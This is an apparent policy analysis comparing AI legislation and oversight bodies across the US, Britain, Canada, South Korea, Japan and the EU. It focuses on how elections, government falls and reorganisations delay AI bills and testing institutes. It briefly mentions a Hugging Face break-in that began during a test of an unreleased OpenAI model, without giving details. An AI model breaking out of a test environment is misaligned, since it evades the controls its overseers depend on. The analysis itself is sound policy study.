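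Both parties acted after the election roughly as this reasoning predicts. According to Vedomosti, Obernolte told reporters that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress met. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan, a Democrat, outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers.

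The election may not have been her only reason. Many state lawmakers and advocacy groups had objected to preemption, and the summer's AI incidents had made strict rules more popular. Some Democrats did not want to wait. Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill before the session ended, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Lieu's bill also shows the risk of writing a law quickly after an incident. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released,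 so the bill might not have applied.

### The bills of late 2026

Three stronger proposals appeared within about two weeks. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

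**Three federal proposals in early December 2026**

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Party support | Both parties | Democratic | Democratic |
| Who examines models or developers | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards | Approval before release | Audits and disclosure, with power to block dangerous models |
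| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating how companies develop AI. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

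Government evaluators would see a model before a company started using it internally, which would help with dangers that arise before release. But the government would need enough skilled staff to do this in several companies at once. Independent organisations could grow faster, though a company that pays its own auditor has some influence over it. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would delay every release, including those that later turn out to be harmless, so a slow or understaffed regulator could hold up the whole industry.

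Reports differ on whether Obernolte supports the FRONTIER Act, mainly because two versions share the name. He sponsored the July version (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In early December, he had not joined the revised version, though Trahan was still discussing it with him. This is not surprising, since Trahan's change on preemption removed much of what he had wanted from the bill.

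All three proposals allow states to pass stronger laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). This is a large change from June, when the leading bipartisan draft would have frozen state laws for three years. Allowing stronger state laws makes the bills easier to pass in a Democratic House, but it removes the main benefit that Republicans and many companies had hoped to get from a federal law.

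Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January, when the old Congress ends. The late 2026 bills are therefore best understood as opening positions for the next Congress, where Democrats have yet to decide which committee will handle them.

As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea.

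These disputes are within one party, so counting parties would not reveal them. A special panel could give members more time to learn about AI and combine the competing bills. But House select committees often lack the power to send bills to the floor. If Jeffries created a panel without that power, AI bills would still have to pass through the existing committees, and the panel could delay them further.

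## What happens to a planned AI law when a government falls?

In a parliamentary system, a government can fall at any time and its unfinished bills can lapse as a result, whereas members of the US Congress know years in advance when their bills will expire. Canada lost its AI bill this way in January 2025. But instability explains fewer of the delays to AI laws than one might expect. British ministers had postponed their AI bill twice before their prime minister was in serious trouble, and South Korea passed its AI law 12 days after its parliament impeached the president.

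### How a fall delays a bill

In most parliaments, a bill that has not passed by the end of the session or term usually lapses. British MPs can vote to carry a bill over into the next session, but without that vote it fails (Full Fact, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). A later government can reuse the text, but it has to take the bill through every stage again.

The customs that restrain caretaker governments differ by country. A Belgian caretaker cabinet deals only with "current affairs", meaning routine, urgent or already well-advanced business. The Dutch parliament draws up a list of controversial subjects that must wait for the next cabinet. Under Canada's guidelines for election campaigns, ministers should avoid decisions that a successor could not easily reverse, unless the decisions are urgent or the opposition agrees. Most of these customs would delay a new and disputed law on AI developers.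 The delay can be long. Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its June 2010 election.

New ministers can delay a bill even when the same party stays in power. They have to learn the subject, and they may distrust their predecessors' plans and order another consultation. A leader who is struggling to stay in office may also drop a bill that would win few votes.

The risk that a government will fall can influence which bills ministers choose long before any fall. If a government has a 3% chance of falling each month, a bill that needs 31 months, the time Canada's AI bill had spent in Parliament when it lapsed, has a 39% chance of passing before the government falls. A bill that needs three months, as Japan's AI law did, has a 91% chance. Ministers who don't expect to last therefore have a reason to choose simple bills that few people oppose.

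### Britain's missing bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech two weeks after the election said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls more tentative. The speech did not name an AI bill, though the press had expected one. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* suggested that the government was so new that it might not have worked out the details.

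Ministers planned a narrow bill. It would have required developers to give their models to the AI Security Institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Jackson (2025) notes in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already agreed in November 2023 to government testing before release. The bill would have made that agreement legally binding.

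In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. The government had indicated that a draft would be ready by the end of 2024, according to Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. No draft appeared, and in February 2025 ministers postponed the bill until at least the summer.

It is unclear how much of the postponed bill had been written. Two anonymous Labour sources gave the Guardian different accounts, according to Computing. One said there were "no hard proposals", while the other said a bill had been ready before Christmas but ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also says the government was drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI.

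In June 2025 the government postponed the bill a second time, for at least a year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that ministers now wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright. This tied a fairly simple testing duty to a much more bitter dispute over the government's plan to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, publishers and the House of Lords were fighting that plan.

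Nine months later, the technology secretary abandoned the opt-out and said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash*. This left the copyright half of the enlarged bill without a policy.

That technology secretary was Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle in a reshuffle in September 2025. When she took over, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* pointed out that the government had not even published a consultation. Holmes says one was due in the autumn, but it did not appear then or the following spring.

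In December 2025, more than 100 members of both Houses of Parliament, from several parties, called for binding AI rules. Kendall's department replied that AI was already regulated, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour parliamentarian who backed the call blamed "competing priorities" for the delay.

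The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, again contained no AI bill. Labour had just lost more than 1,000 council seats in local elections, and many of its MPs wanted Keir Starmer to step down. He resigned as party leader on 22 June, and Andy Burnham succeeded him as prime minister on 20 July, according to WKYU's *Keir Starmer resigns, Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026). Starmer left office without introducing the compulsory testing his government had planned.

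### Did the turmoil cause the delay?

Coalition fragmentation is an unlikely explanation. Labour governed alone and had 403 of the 650 MPs when Starmer left, according to Nairametrics' *Andy Burnham becomes UK prime minister after Keir Starmer resigns* (2026). A large party can have factions that behave like coalition partners, but there is little sign that a Labour faction was blocking this bill, and most of the backbenchers who spoke up wanted it sooner.

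Government instability fits the dates only in part.

**The British bill and the prime minister's position**

| Date | What happened to the bill | Prime minister's position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | King's Speech promises legislation but names no bill | Starmer has just won a landslide |
| December 2024 | Expected draft does not appear | Secure |
| February 2025 | Ministers postpone the bill to the summer | Secure |
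| June 2025 | Ministers postpone it for at least another year and add copyright | Less popular, but no leadership contest in sight |
| Autumn 2025 | Expected consultation does not appear | Weaker; new technology secretary |
| May 2026 | King's Speech leaves the bill out | Starmer close to resigning |
| July to early December 2026 | Still no bill | Burnham newly in office with wide support |

About 14 of the 29 months since the promise passed before Kendall replaced Kyle, and more than four have passed since Burnham took office. Even if instability caused all of the delay between those two changes, it would explain less than half of the total.

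A short crisis can still do lasting damage if it comes when a government is choosing its bills for the next session. Starmer's crisis peaked in the week of the King's Speech. However, Holmes had written two months earlier, before the local elections, that the speech seemed unlikely to contain an AI bill. He had reason to complain because he was campaigning for his own bill, but his prediction was right.

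Starmer also didn't scale back his promises in response to the crisis. Two days before the speech, he said that "incremental change won't cut it", and techUK (2026), a trade association, called the programme more assertive than the first year's, though it warned that some of the bills might not survive the instability. The programme included a planned Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test AI products under relaxed rules, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Since the government could find time for that bill, it could probably have found time for a short one on testing models.

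### Washington and investment

The usual explanation for the first two delays is that ministers feared a hostile reaction from the Trump administration and the loss of investment. Computing, Tech Monitor, Jackson and Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) all report some version of it, but they all draw on the Guardian's anonymous sources, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the Guardian's report.

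Some public evidence supports it. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" in Europe. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk explained why the bill had not appeared.

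The British government was cautious about regulating AI developers before Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024. It had already softened its promise in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The timing is still consistent with Trump's win contributing to the delay, since the British draft failed to appear the following month.

The pursuit of investment could explain that earlier caution. Two academics, Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, told the New Statesman (2025) that ministers seemed afraid of "hobbling a potential cash cow". In a Commons debate in December 2025, a minister spoke of laws that "balance growth and safety" and mentioned almost £500 million for a unit to build up British AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025).

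Ministers may have overestimated what the bill would cost. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that put the cost of a five-year delay in rolling out AI in Britain at more than £150 billion. Requiring a few developers to submit their models for testing would not have delayed the rollout across the rest of the economy by anything close to five years. Developers could still have threatened to release their models later in Britain than elsewhere, and ministers would have struggled to tell whether they meant it.

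Britain's fear of Washington is hard to separate from its pursuit of investment, because most of the investors are American. Events in 2026 offer a rough test. The Trump administration began intervening in model releases in June, and in late July Trump said that his administration was "looking at controls". A British testing law should have looked less provocative after that. If Washington had been the main obstacle, Britain should have moved closer to a bill that summer, but it didn't. The test is imperfect because Trump soon afterwards rejected calls from technology leaders to slow AI development.

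Labour also broke promises that had nothing to do with AI. Full Fact lists an Energy Independence Act, a draft ban on conversion practices and an equality bill on race and disability, all promised in 2024 and still undelivered in May 2026. Washington had no obvious interest in most of these, so the AI bill was probably delayed partly because no powerful minister treated it as urgent.

### A new prime minister and the same policy

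If Starmer's weakness had been the main obstacle, Burnham's arrival should have removed it. Burnham had nominations from 379 of Labour's 403 MPs and about three years before the next election. He also kept the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and promoted him to the cabinet, so the brief did not pass to a newcomer. Narayan had kept working during the change of leader, giving evidence to MPs on 8 July, after Starmer resigned as party leader and before Burnham was appointed (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

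Narayan said on 3 August that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to CNA's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*. He argued that the AI Security Institute already saw almost every frontier model from Western companies before release.

That access proved less secure than he had suggested. The American block on foreign testing soon interrupted it, and he had to lobby to get it back. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when a journalist asked whether the new arrangement would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about that. With a law, Britain could have kept untested models off its own market, but this would not have solved the whole problem, because American developers might have faced a British order to hand over a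 model and an American order to withhold it.

By the autumn Narayan was arguing that a bill was unnecessary. At Labour's conference he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

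John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in the same article, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train on its own or licensed material, and one that copies without permission will usually face a civil claim from the owner rather than prosecution. The argument also leaves out the models that matter most to Britain, which companies train in the United States and sell to British users. A shortage of British data centres does not protect anyone from those models.

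Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence. Such bills come from MPs who are not ministers and rarely become law without the government's help. Sobel's bill would define superintelligence as an AI system capable of seriously damaging national security, and would let the government restrict "precursors" to it. That definition could cover a fairly ordinary model that is very good at hacking, but miss a more general one until somebody showed it was dangerous. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November 2026. Mondaq did not expect it to get much further.

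Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In September, the committee called for an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems and a single regulator, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. That bill would be much broader than the one Labour promised. In a Lords debate in June, one peer wanted a committee of both Houses to examine any AI bill before it is formally introduced (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). This might settle disputes like the one over copyright early, but it would delay the bill by months.

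Burnham prefers to act internationally first, and plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global code on AI. By 30 November he was warning that AI could outpace human control, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. The next King's Speech is probably a year away, but he could introduce an AI bill sooner, because governments can introduce bills that the last speech did not mention. He is secure in office and has a large majority, but has so far chosen not to do so.

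### Canada's bill dies twice

Canada is a better example of a government's fall ending a bill. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The first version would have put duties on "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. After ChatGPT appeared, the industry minister proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems too.

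A House of Commons committee began going through the bill clause by clause in April 2024. It had not finished by 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. The prorogation ended the session, so the bill lapsed.

The bill was already in difficulty. The Liberals had no majority, and in September 2024 the New Democrats, a smaller party to their left, had ended an agreement to support the government. Critics also complained that the government had consulted too few people before writing the AI part. That part was in the same bill as privacy reform, so a dispute over one could also delay the other.

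After prorogation, the House could have agreed to restore the bill at the stage it had reached. But Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March, called an election before Parliament met again. Dissolving Parliament ruled out restoring the bill, so a new government would have to introduce it again.

Carney's Liberals won the election, though again without a majority. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. Trudeau's fall had ended the bill, and Solomon did not bring it back because the Liberals, still in power, had changed their policy.

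American pressure may also have influenced that choice. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American technology companies, to restart trade talks with the United States. The reversal shows that such pressure could change Canadian technology policy, but not that it changed AI policy.

### South Korea legislates in a crisis

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with 260 votes from the 264 members present, and the next day it impeached the acting president too.

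South Korea's AI act passed despite the martial law crisis because bills there do not depend on the president staying in office. The National Assembly has its own four-year term, and the opposition held a majority in it. The main parties had also settled their differences over the act before the crisis. The responsible committee had merged 19 bills into one and approved it in November, a week before the president declared martial law.

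An acting president could still have vetoed the AI act. Han Duck-soo, who held the post in mid-December, vetoed six other bills that the opposition had passed. Unlike those bills, the AI act had the support of both main parties, and the government of Han's successor promulgated it in January 2025.

South Korea's AI bill survived an extraordinary crisis, but an earlier bill had failed in much calmer conditions. The earlier bill got through a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed in May 2024, when the Assembly's term ended as scheduled.

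### Do weak governments pass weaker laws?

In 2024, while Japan's government still had a majority in the lower house, a group of lawmakers from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed duties for frontier AI developers, with penalties for breaking them. The government lost its majority that October and then needed opposition votes to pass laws. Seven months later, parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which contains no penalties.

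Japan would probably have passed a mild law even if the government had kept its majority. The lawmakers' proposal for penalties was never government policy. The expert group that did the preparatory work for the act started in August 2024, before the election, and preferred to rely on existing laws and voluntary action by companies.

In theory, a government that loses its majority needs a law the opposition will accept, which is not always a weaker one. On the scale of regulation used earlier, suppose the existing rules stand at 0 and the government wants 6. With a majority, it can pass 6. If it needs votes from a party that prefers 2, the strictest law it can pass is 4, because that party would rather keep the existing rules than accept anything stricter. If it needs votes from a party that prefers 8, it can still pass 6, and that party may push for more.

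South Korea's act fits the idea a little better. Its duties are enforceable, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Almost every member of the Assembly could support a law that mild. But the small fine also suited a country that wanted to promote its own AI industry, and the parties had agreed on the bill before the president fell.

Strong governments have weakened their laws too, as California's Democrats did when they gave up their ban on dangerous releases. Short, mild bills seem more likely to survive political trouble, but these cases don't show that the trouble made them mild.

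### Late authorities in the EU

The EU's AI Act gave each member government until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce the parts of the Act left to member states. One kind checks AI systems on the market, and another approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Most governments missed the deadline. Because they all had the same task and deadline, their timing can be compared more fairly than the timing of national AI laws.

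**Seven EU governments and the August 2025 deadline**

| Country | Government at the deadline | Named its authorities in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Coalition in office since 2022 | Yes |
| Lithuania | Prime minister had resigned two days earlier | Yes |
| Italy | Coalition in office since 2022 | No; law passed in September 2025 |
| Finland | Coalition in office since 2023 | No; law in force from January 2026 |
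| Germany | New coalition in office since May 2025 | No |
| Netherlands | Caretaker cabinet since June 2025 | No |
| France | Minority government that fell five weeks later | No |

Germany, the Netherlands and France fit the instability explanation. Germany's previous coalition had collapsed in November 2024, and the new one had less than three months before the deadline for naming an authority. Caretaker customs only partly excuse the Dutch cabinet, which could have argued that naming an authority was a legal obligation and not a new policy.

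But Italy and Finland had stable governments and were also late. Lithuania was on time because its parliament had changed the law before the prime minister resigned. One of the three stable governments in the table met the deadline, as did one of the four unstable ones, but seven countries are too few to rule out an effect of instability.

These delays make little difference to frontier developers such as OpenAI, because the Commission's AI Office supervises their models directly, whoever governs the Netherlands. They matter more to a Dutch company selling recruitment software, which may not know which national office to contact.

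## Does a permanent civil service keep oversight going between governments?

A permanent civil service can keep a government testing AI models when ministers change, but it cannot place developers under legal duties that politicians do not want. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked under three prime ministers without gaining any power over the companies whose models it tests. In the United States, voluntary testing survived the change of president in January 2025, but on his first day the new president ended developers' binding duty to report their largest training runs.

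### What officials keep and what they lose

Officials who stay in their jobs when the government changes keep their knowledge and tools. For example, a team that has spent two years checking whether models can help with cyberattacks knows which tests are informative and whom to call at each developer. The AI Security Institute has published many of its tools, including a testing package called Inspect, so other researchers could keep using them even if the institute closed. Officials can also keep a draft bill until a minister asks for it.

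But officials can't give themselves legal powers or a budget, and a draft bill is useless without a minister who wants it. When Mark Carney took office in Canada, the text of the lapsed AI bill was still available, but his AI minister chose not to revive it.

Even an existing legal power may go unused without political support. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign firms that cannot buy advanced American technology without a licence. Four former officials described the department's work on chip smuggling in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department*. The department's power to add firms to the list had not changed, but one of the officials said that a full year had passed with no additions, for the first time in 18 years.

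Belgium is the best-known example of a country kept running by its civil service. During its 541 days under a caretaker cabinet in 2010 and 2011, officials went on collecting taxes and paying pensions. Belgium also chaired the EU's Council for six months, joined the air campaign over Libya and bought the Belgian arm of Dexia, a failing bank. Parliament passed a few new laws, including one that set quotas for women on company boards.

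Pension reform and a new division of powers between the regions had to wait for a full government. Ministries could also spend only one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month until parliament passed a budget for 2011. Under that rule, a body with the £66 million a year that Britain has for AI testing could spend £5.5 million a month, while a planned regulator with no previous budget would get nothing. Going without a full government is probably harder than Belgium's experience suggests, because its regional governments and the EU were working normally throughout.

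### How agencies become strong or weak

Some agencies gain enough influence to get new powers. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a study of American agencies between 1862 and 1928, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that an agency could win policies that politicians had not planned if it had its own goals, the ability to carry them out and a good reputation among many different groups. Politicians then found it politically damaging to refuse what the agency wanted.

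One of Carpenter's cases resembles AI testing. Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture from the early 1880s, studied food additives but had little power to control them. He tested preservatives on volunteers and built alliances with doctors, women's clubs and state food inspectors. In 1906 Congress passed a food and drug law and gave his bureau the job of examining products. Wiley had served under five presidents by then, which shows that an official can take decades to gain this kind of authority.

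Terry Moe, another political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that many agencies never become effective because opponents who cannot stop a new agency try to design it badly. When Congress legislated on workplace safety in 1970, for example, unions wanted the Labor Department to do everything, while business groups wanted to limit its power. Under the compromise, the department set the rules and inspected workplaces, but a separate commission heard appeals and an institute in another department did the research.

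Moe also thought that an agency's supporters can make it rigid. If they expect to lose power, they write detailed duties into law so that the next government cannot quietly drop them. This is risky for AI because a detailed rule may soon be out of date.

California fits Moe's theory, since Scott Wiener gave up a planned AI regulator to win support for his first bill. The British institute fits it less well, because Rishi Sunak's government wanted it and still gave it no legal powers. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes research that would inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation. A research body needed no act of parliament, so it could start work quickly.

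### Three bodies compared

**Public bodies that examine frontier models**

| | Britain: AI Security Institute | United States: CAISSI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision, 2023 | Government decision, 2023 | Commission decision, 2024; powers under the AI Act |
| Annual budget | £66 million, before an increase announced in October 2026 | About $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
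| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very small | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models and order recalls; the Commission can impose fines |
| Changes of leader since it began | Two prime ministers replaced | One president replaced | None |

Britain's AI Security Institute has kept most of its original purpose despite its new name. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told MPs that he had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name to reflect the institute's focus on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. But in June 2026 it was still researching whether AI systems behave as intended and whether people can control those that do not.

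The American body has been less stable. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, following an instruction from Trump that Morales (2026) reported on 30 September in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

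Frequent changes of leadership have probably harmed the centre more than its new names have. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman then became acting director while running the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

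The centre's budget is roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press (2026), and the gap is likely to grow. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for its institute in October. AFP does not say how many years the money covers, but if it covers three, the institute's annual budget will rise by about 60%.

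The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position. The Commission set up the office by its own decision and could reorganise it in the same way, but the AI Act would still require the Commission to supervise developers. Removing that duty would take a new law. The arrangement has not yet been through a change of Commission president, because Ursula von der Leyen has held the post since before the office began. A reluctant Commission could also open few investigations despite the Act.

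### What survived the repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to report on training runs of more than 10^26 computing operations, including how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to require quarterly reports, but it had not finished it when Biden left office.

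The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Once Trump repealed it, civil servants could not have kept the reporting duty in force, however much they knew about AI, because the duty depended on a presidential order.

The testing body survived. It had signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and by summer 2026 it was also working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An industry consortium set up alongside it also survived, though the government renamed the consortium in May 2026 and gave it a new emphasis on innovation while keeping some of its earlier work.

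The institute may have survived because it imposed nothing on developers and so gave the new administration little reason to close it. When Trump's order of June 2026 invited developers to share models early, his officials could use the institute's existing testing team.

A finished regulation would probably have outlasted the order, but perhaps by only a few months. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting AI chip exports, and the Trump administration rolled it back in May. Statutes are harder to undo. The EU took seven months just to postpone parts of the AI Act.

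### Britain abolishes its technology department

Britain's institute faced a different kind of disruption in July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in his first week as prime minister. Sunak had created the department in February 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the new structure.

**Where DSIT's main functions went**

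| Function | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and the use of AI in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| Science, innovation and emerging technologies | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Government Digital Service, telecoms and online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to the business magazine Raconteur.

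A British prime minister can make such changes without asking parliament first. The Institute for Government's *What is a machinery of government change?* explains that the government usually has to submit a formal order transferring the functions, but that the order generally takes effect unless MPs object. No statute tied the AI Security Institute to DSIT, so moving it was particularly easy.

Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) quotes two people who knew the old arrangement well and objected on 20 July, before Burnham confirmed the change. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI, said it would waste the time of the government's most senior technology officials. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, said reorganisations "basically distract departments for a year". Both men had a stake in the old department,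 which housed programmes they had helped to build.

Past reorganisations support their warning about delay. The Institute for Government, a think tank, quotes an official saying that a business department created in 2016 took about two years to work properly as a single organisation. The Starmer government moved the Government Digital Service into DSIT in 2024, and a committee of MPs later found that this had delayed the government's plans for digital services (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). After Burnham's announcement, a consultant who works with the government said he had given up on getting any work done before September or October (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

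The financial cost is less certain. The Institute for Government estimates that a new policy department or a medium-sized merger costs about £15 million upfront on average, though lost productivity can cost much more. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* mentions bills of hundreds of millions of pounds. The institute's most expensive example is the Department for Work and Pensions, which cost about £170 million to create, mainly because its staff received a better pay deal. Nobody has published an estimate for DSIT's abolition. If each of the three receiving departments incurred the average upfront cost, the total would be £45 million.

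Losing a few experts could damage oversight more than losing the bill. Hogarth has also warned that civil servants leave after arbitrary reorganisations. If a fifth of a testing team leaves every year, about 51% of the original members remain after three years. If a reorganisation causes two-fifths to leave in one of those years, about 38% remain.

The government argued that technology is part of every industry and public service and so should not sit in a separate department. For AI, it also wanted the strategy close to the prime minister, who can settle disputes between departments. The MPs who criticised the 2024 move partly agreed, because they thought the Cabinet Office should have kept the Government Digital Service. Dunlop is less convinced that being at the centre helps, since the service struggled to modernise other departments even when it was in the Cabinet Office.

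Burnham moved AI policy to the centre but divided it. The government's AI incubator went to the culture department with the digital service, and the business department took on emerging technologies. Dom Hallas, who runs a lobby group for start-ups, said in City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* that splitting the work among three departments might make it harder to deliver. But he thought Narayan could make up for some of the damage.

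The institute itself seems to have suffered little so far. It was testing the latest models less than three months after the announcement, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It was then promised extra money, and Burnham cited its judgement when he warned MPs about AI on 30 November. Any delay caused by the reorganisation is hard to identify because the American block on foreign testing also interrupted the institute's work that year.

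Some of the AI Security Institute's leaders have changed. Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as the institute's technology chief and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September, but remains as vice-chair. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her departure from those jobs to personal circumstances, so it is not evidence for Hogarth's warning. An interim director was in charge of the institute in June, and by November it had two directors, who signed a letter to Burnham.

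The United States also planned to move AI testing closer to its leader, by transferring three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House, according to CNA's October report *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters hope this will bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear the White House will suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Britain moved its whole institute, but the American plan would take senior people out of a small body that already lacks a permanent director.

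### When continuity preserves inaction

A stable civil service can also help a weak policy survive. Britain has relied on existing regulators to oversee AI since at least 2022, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. That approach has outlasted several prime ministers and a change of ruling party, even though the Tony Blair Institute found that many of these regulators lacked the money, powers and technical staff for the job.

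In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. In October, after a reshuffle, a member of the Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd's answer, also published by Parallel Parliament, used almost the same words.

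Civil servants usually draft such answers, so the repetition may reflect their attachment to the existing system. But ministers approve the answers and may have agreed with them. The government had also planned a bill to make the institute an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers, which suggests that officials were willing to change course. The government has not published the official advice on that bill, which would show who lost interest in it.

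Closeness to developers is a more serious concern. Britain's institute depends on companies for access to their models before release, so its staff have a reason to avoid upsetting those companies. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. When Burnham was about to abolish DSIT, the trade association techUK and Hallas's start-up group praised the institute in a joint letter. Carpenter would count such allies as a strength, but an agency that needs the industry's support may hesitate to ask for powers the industry opposes.

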